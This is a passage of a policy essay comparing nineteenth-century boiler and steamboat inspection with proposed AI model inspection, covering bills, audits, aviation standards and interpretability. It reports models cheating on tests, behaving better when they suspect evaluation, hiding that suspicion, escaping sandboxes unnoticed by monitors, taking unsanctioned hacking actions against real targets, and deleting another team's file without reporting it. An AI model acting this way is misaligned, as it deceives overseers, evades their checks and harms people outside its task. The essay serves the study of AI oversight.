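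The comparison with the 1838 steamboat act is only partly fair to SB 1047. Congress in 1838 left the details to no expert body, so local inspectors had to manage on their own. SB 1047 would have created a board, as Massachusetts did for boilers after the Brockton explosion. Delegating the details worked in Massachusetts and under the federal act of 1871, which Lindsey praises for setting up a central service that could make safety rules.

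Congress had less excuse for omitting a test in 1838 than California had in 2024. Congress could have copied a known pressure test into its act, but California had no equivalent to copy into SB 1047.

The objection to Lindsey is that details written too early can be worse than none, and the best example is in the same note. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk at least 60 yards in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, carrying a red flag. The speed limit was four miles per hour, or two in towns. Members had argued over whether the distance should be 60 yards or 100, and whether it should be a minimum or a maximum, without much evidence for any of these. They were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons. By the 1890s the same rules applied to cars weighing about one ton, and Parliament did not drop the flag until 1896. Critics have long blamed the law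 for Britain's late start in making cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

SB 1047 had a similar problem in its one exact provision, which limited the bill to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. A projection that Lindsey cites put the cost of that much computing at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months, and a developer could then train a model of the size the bill was meant to cover without being subject to it. From 2027, the state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from the industry.

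The July version of the FRONTIER Act drops the $100 million test but keeps the limit of 10^26 calculations. According to Lori Trahan's office, the new official could raise that limit by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so if developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

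## Whether an inspector could check that a model is aligned

All three federal bills would have someone evaluate advanced AI models. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 could use a pump and a gauge to test a boiler, but an AI inspector would need a way to distinguish an aligned model from one that only looks aligned.

### Why the pressure test works

In a hydrostatic test, the boiler carries a heavier load than it will in service. A shell that holds 150 psi will hold 100, because the stress in the plate rises in proportion to the pressure. Engineers can calculate that stress in advance, and steel behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. The test can miss a fault like the Brockton seam's hidden crack, but engineers can work out how much strength a seam could lose and still pass the test.

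To test an AI model's behavior, a tester gives it a job in which it could misbehave, such as repairing a program when it could tamper with the tests instead, and records what it does. The closest equivalent to the extra pressure in a boiler test is extra temptation, which the tester can add by making the job impossible to do honestly or by suggesting that nobody will check. If temptation worked like pressure, a model that resisted a strong temptation would resist every weaker one.

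Nobody has found a scale that orders temptations like that. In November 2026 the research group Goodhart Labs ran an unfinished benchmark of such traps on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that in nearly every environment the model almost never cheated, but it cheated often in two, which brought the average to about 10 percent. An inspector who happened to leave out those two would have seen almost no cheating, and nothing about the other environments would have warned of the problem.

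AI testing has one advantage over boiler testing. Copies of a model are identical, so a tester who examines one has examined them all, whereas boilers built from the same drawings can differ in their steel. An inspector can also compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's file, which changes if anyone alters a single number in it. That would prevent the kind of substitution that happened at Grenfell, provided the inspector also recorded the instructions and tools the model would have in use.

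### A model that suspects a test

Inspectors of steel don't face the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96 percent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

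A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. The 96 percent figure also has no comparison, because the news report does not give the share of real jobs in which Mythos 5.2 considers the same possibility. If that share is also 96 percent, the figure would not show that the model can tell tests from real jobs.

Some models can tell that they are being tested and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognized four out of five evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. But it mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An inspector who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognized a test.

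Inspection depends on whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, and the evidence on this is mixed. peralice took one trap in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs and added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits earlier work at Apollo Research. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduced it.

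*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose improved their results substantially, and giving them a wrong purpose made the results worse. The models may have been guessing, often badly, at what the tester wanted, in which case the tests made them look less safe than they were.

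A small calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that a model tampers with tests in a share *r* of real jobs, and that in a share *a* of test jobs it suspects a test and behaves perfectly. The tester then measures:

observed rate = r × (1 - a)

Under the imaginary law that fails any model with ten or more cases of tampering in 1,000 jobs, a model with nine cases, or 0.9 percent, would pass. If *a* were 0.96, its real rate would be 0.9 ÷ 0.04, or 22.5 percent. That is close to a worst case, since it assumes that even a passing suspicion makes the model behave perfectly. If suspicion instead cut tampering by as much as peralice's added line did, and the model suspected every test, the real rate would be about 4 percent. If the model were like those in the OpenAI study, the real rate might be below 0.9 percent. An inspector cannot correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed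 allowance like ASME's factor of safety, because both the size and the direction of the error vary between models.

A model that noticed every test would not be a problem for an inspector if it behaved the same in real use. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. But checking this means comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and only the developer has the records of real use. OpenAI says it has started to track the difference.

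### What a failed test shows

A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, but an inspector would not need a precise rate to conclude that something is wrong.

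The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies and found that its reasons for believing this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that testers count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe nothing is real. That seems right for inspections, because an agent that convinces itself its victims are imaginary is dangerous in much the same way as one that does not care about harming them.

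Tests can also rank models, at least roughly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the job properly or crosses a line to finish it. In an example that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, including these:

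| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

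Chance could easily explain the order of the first two models in this table, but not the difference between the top and bottom. Gray Swan averages over 25 scenarios and, according to Faisal, repeats each variant five times. If that comes to a few hundred runs per model, the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent is only a run or two.

The ranking also depends on whose test is used, and the results differ more than two competent inspectors' would if they used different gauges on the same boiler. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same score, but on the Goodhart Labs benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated in roughly 30 percent of runs, about three times as often as Fable 5.2.

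Testers also miss some cheating. AISI uses an automatic monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, and describes the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. So a regulator could reasonably use a test like Gray Swan's to keep a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs away from important work, but the test does not support the much stronger claim needed to certify that a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs is aligned.

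### Watching models at work

Boiler inspectors return every year, and an AI inspector could likewise use evidence gathered after a model's release. Companies already use one AI model to monitor another, checking its actions and often the reasoning it writes as it works. The law could require developers to run such monitors and show an inspector how often the monitors catch planted misbehavior.

Models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

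One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI measured this with mathematics problems. Without writing any working, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out of their written reasoning whatever a tester tells them to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

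AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

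### Judging how the model was made

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem decades ago. They accepted that nobody could test flight software for long enough to show it was safe, so they judged it by how its developers had made it. But the two main checks in DO-178C, the current standard for flight software, have little meaning when applied to a trained neural network.

Tracing connects each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds, and the behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A developer can write "do not tamper with the tests" in a requirements document but cannot point to the weights that carry it out, and an auditor cannot pick a weight and find the requirement it serves. Under DO-178C, developers must explain or remove code that has no requirement, and by that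 standard the entire network is unexplained.

Coverage fails in a more surprising way. For example, two networks might each have one unit, which multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first network has weights 2 and -1, and the second has weights -1 and 2.

| Inputs | Weights 2, -1 | Weights -1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
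| -1, -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two tests run every line and take both branches of the only decision, so a coverage tool would report that the testing was complete. The two networks give the same answers on those tests but behave differently on the third input, and the coverage report doesn't show this difference. Aligned and misaligned large models of the same design also run the same code, so an inspector would learn almost nothing about which one was aligned by measuring how much of the code the tests exercised.

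An inspector could still examine much of the process, including what data the developer used, whether it ran the tests it promised, who could overrule a bad result, and whether the developer released the same file it tested. These checks would catch carelessness and some dishonesty. They would show that the developer had followed its method, but not whether the method had worked.

### What aviation allows

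Aircraft makers also want to use neural networks, for instance to find a runway in a camera image, so aviation bodies have had to look for replacements. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineers' standards body, and EUROCAE is writing one, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition covers only networks that learn from labeled examples before installation, and excludes any system that keeps learning in flight.

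Under this approach, developers trace some requirements to data instead of code. The developers of the runway finder first define the conditions in which it will work. For example, four ranges of distance, five kinds of light and six kinds of weather make 120 combinations. The developers can count the training images for each combination, collect more where there are too few, and keep a separate set of images for the final test. They then have to show that the network still gives the same answers after being converted to run on the aircraft's computer. The aircraft should ignore the network's output in conditions outside the 120 combinations.

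The European aviation regulator, EASA, sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to the machine. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as part of a team, and at Level 3 it acts largely by itself. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and later extended it to Level 2. The guidance requires the developer to freeze the network before approval. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that EASA planned guidance for Level 3, with no human intervention, for 2028. In November 2025 EASA released a non-binding proposal for public comment, containing detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance, again only for Levels 1 and 2.

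The American regulator, the FAA, has moved more slowly. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance creates no new requirements. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once installed, from "learning" ones, which change in use. It proposes to start with learned systems in lower-risk roles and gain experience from there.

A general-purpose AI model could probably meet these rules' requirement to freeze the network, since developers normally release a model with fixed weights, but it would fail nearly all the other requirements. Nobody can list the conditions in which people will use a chatbot or count the training examples for each. Agents that work for hours unsupervised would fall under Level 3, for which European aviation had no guidance. The aviation industry has decades of practice at approving software, yet it has so far been willing to consider neural networks only in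 small, well-defined jobs, mostly with a person in charge. These rules aren't meant to assess alignment, so I would not read this as a verdict on it, but it suggests how much process inspection can currently cover.

### Who would inspect

Even a good examination needs an examiner whom the developer cannot control. The most detailed plan for one is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared in January. They want private auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security, with access to the inside of the models, training records and staff. They would grade each audit by how much confidence it justifies:

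| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Proposed baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
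| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The plan addresses several weaknesses of the older codes. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as Turkish builders could. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, which for AI might happen within days or weeks. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, could take away an auditor's accreditation.

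The highest level in the plan by Brundage and colleagues is about deception by the company. An honest developer could give auditors everything they asked for and still have a model that misleads both. The plan does include models that pursue the wrong goal among the risks an audit should cover, but an auditor looking for this would have the same behavioral tests as everyone else, along with better access. Many of the people who wrote the plan also work for organizations that would carry out the audits or insure against the risks, which gives them expertise and an interest in the outcome.

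Today's reviews can rest on limited evidence. In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. But a boiler inspector who could read only the owner's account of a boiler would not have inspected it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

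Government institutes are more independent and often get early access, but AISI has no power to stop a release. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to help industry develop practices that could later become formal standards.

In Britain, insurers inspected boilers more thoroughly than the state did in France. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. The company combines certification under the standard with insurance, so it has a reason similar to the boiler insurers' to care whether inspections are done well. The standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and it covers problems such as leaks of customer data and unreliable answers more than how a developer trains the underlying model.

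Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. For years insurers sold policies against hacking based largely on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Insurers kept premiums low and conditions loose because they could lose customers to less demanding competitors. They began to insist widely on basic measures, such as a second proof of identity at login, only when ransomware losses climbed around 2020. Even then they often took the customer's word for it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics company that had said it used this second check. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found that the check protected the company's firewall but not its servers.

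Insurers became stricter once they had learned from frequent claims which precautions mattered. AI agents that delete files or leak data may soon lead to enough claims for insurers to learn which precautions prevent ordinary failures. But a rare catastrophe would lead to no claims until it was too late, and could cost more than any insurer can pay. Some large insurers have responded by asking American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly, so that companies know whether they are covered.

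### Looking inside the model

X-rays eventually let boiler inspectors see inside welded seams. The hope is that interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing, will let inspectors do something similar for AI. An inspector who could read a model's aims from its internals would not need to worry that it was behaving well only because it was being tested.

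Anthropic used a tool of this kind on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of the model's behavior in automated audits, and a second AI model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked a belief about being tested to something the model then chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

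This is progress, because the method tests for awareness whether or not the model mentions it, and is meant to separate idle suspicion from suspicion that matters. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The model might have refused something it would otherwise have done, or only added a remark. With 43 percent in the earlier formula instead of 96, a measured tampering rate of 0.9 percent could mean a real rate of about 1.6 percent rather than 22.5. That rate is far less alarming, but it would still fail the imaginary law, and it depends on a scoring method that nobody can verify, because nobody knows independently what the model believed.

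Steering is a more direct experiment. Researchers compare a model's internal activity in situations that look like tests with its activity in situations that look real, and treat the difference as a rough signal for "this is a test." They then suppress that signal while the model works and see whether it behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that used steering, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same, or they may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Suppressing the signal can also disturb other things in the model, so a change in behavior is not always easy to interpret.

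Engineers learned to read X-rays of welds by cutting the welds open and comparing what they found with the images. AI researchers can make this comparison only with models in which they have planted a fault themselves. In one such model, a single AI investigator found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. Unlike a weld, a model can also be trained to pass the inspection. If a developer rewards a model during training whenever a readout of its internals looks clean, the model may learn to keep the readout clean without otherwise improving. An inspector would need at least one method of examining the model's internals that the developer had never used in training.
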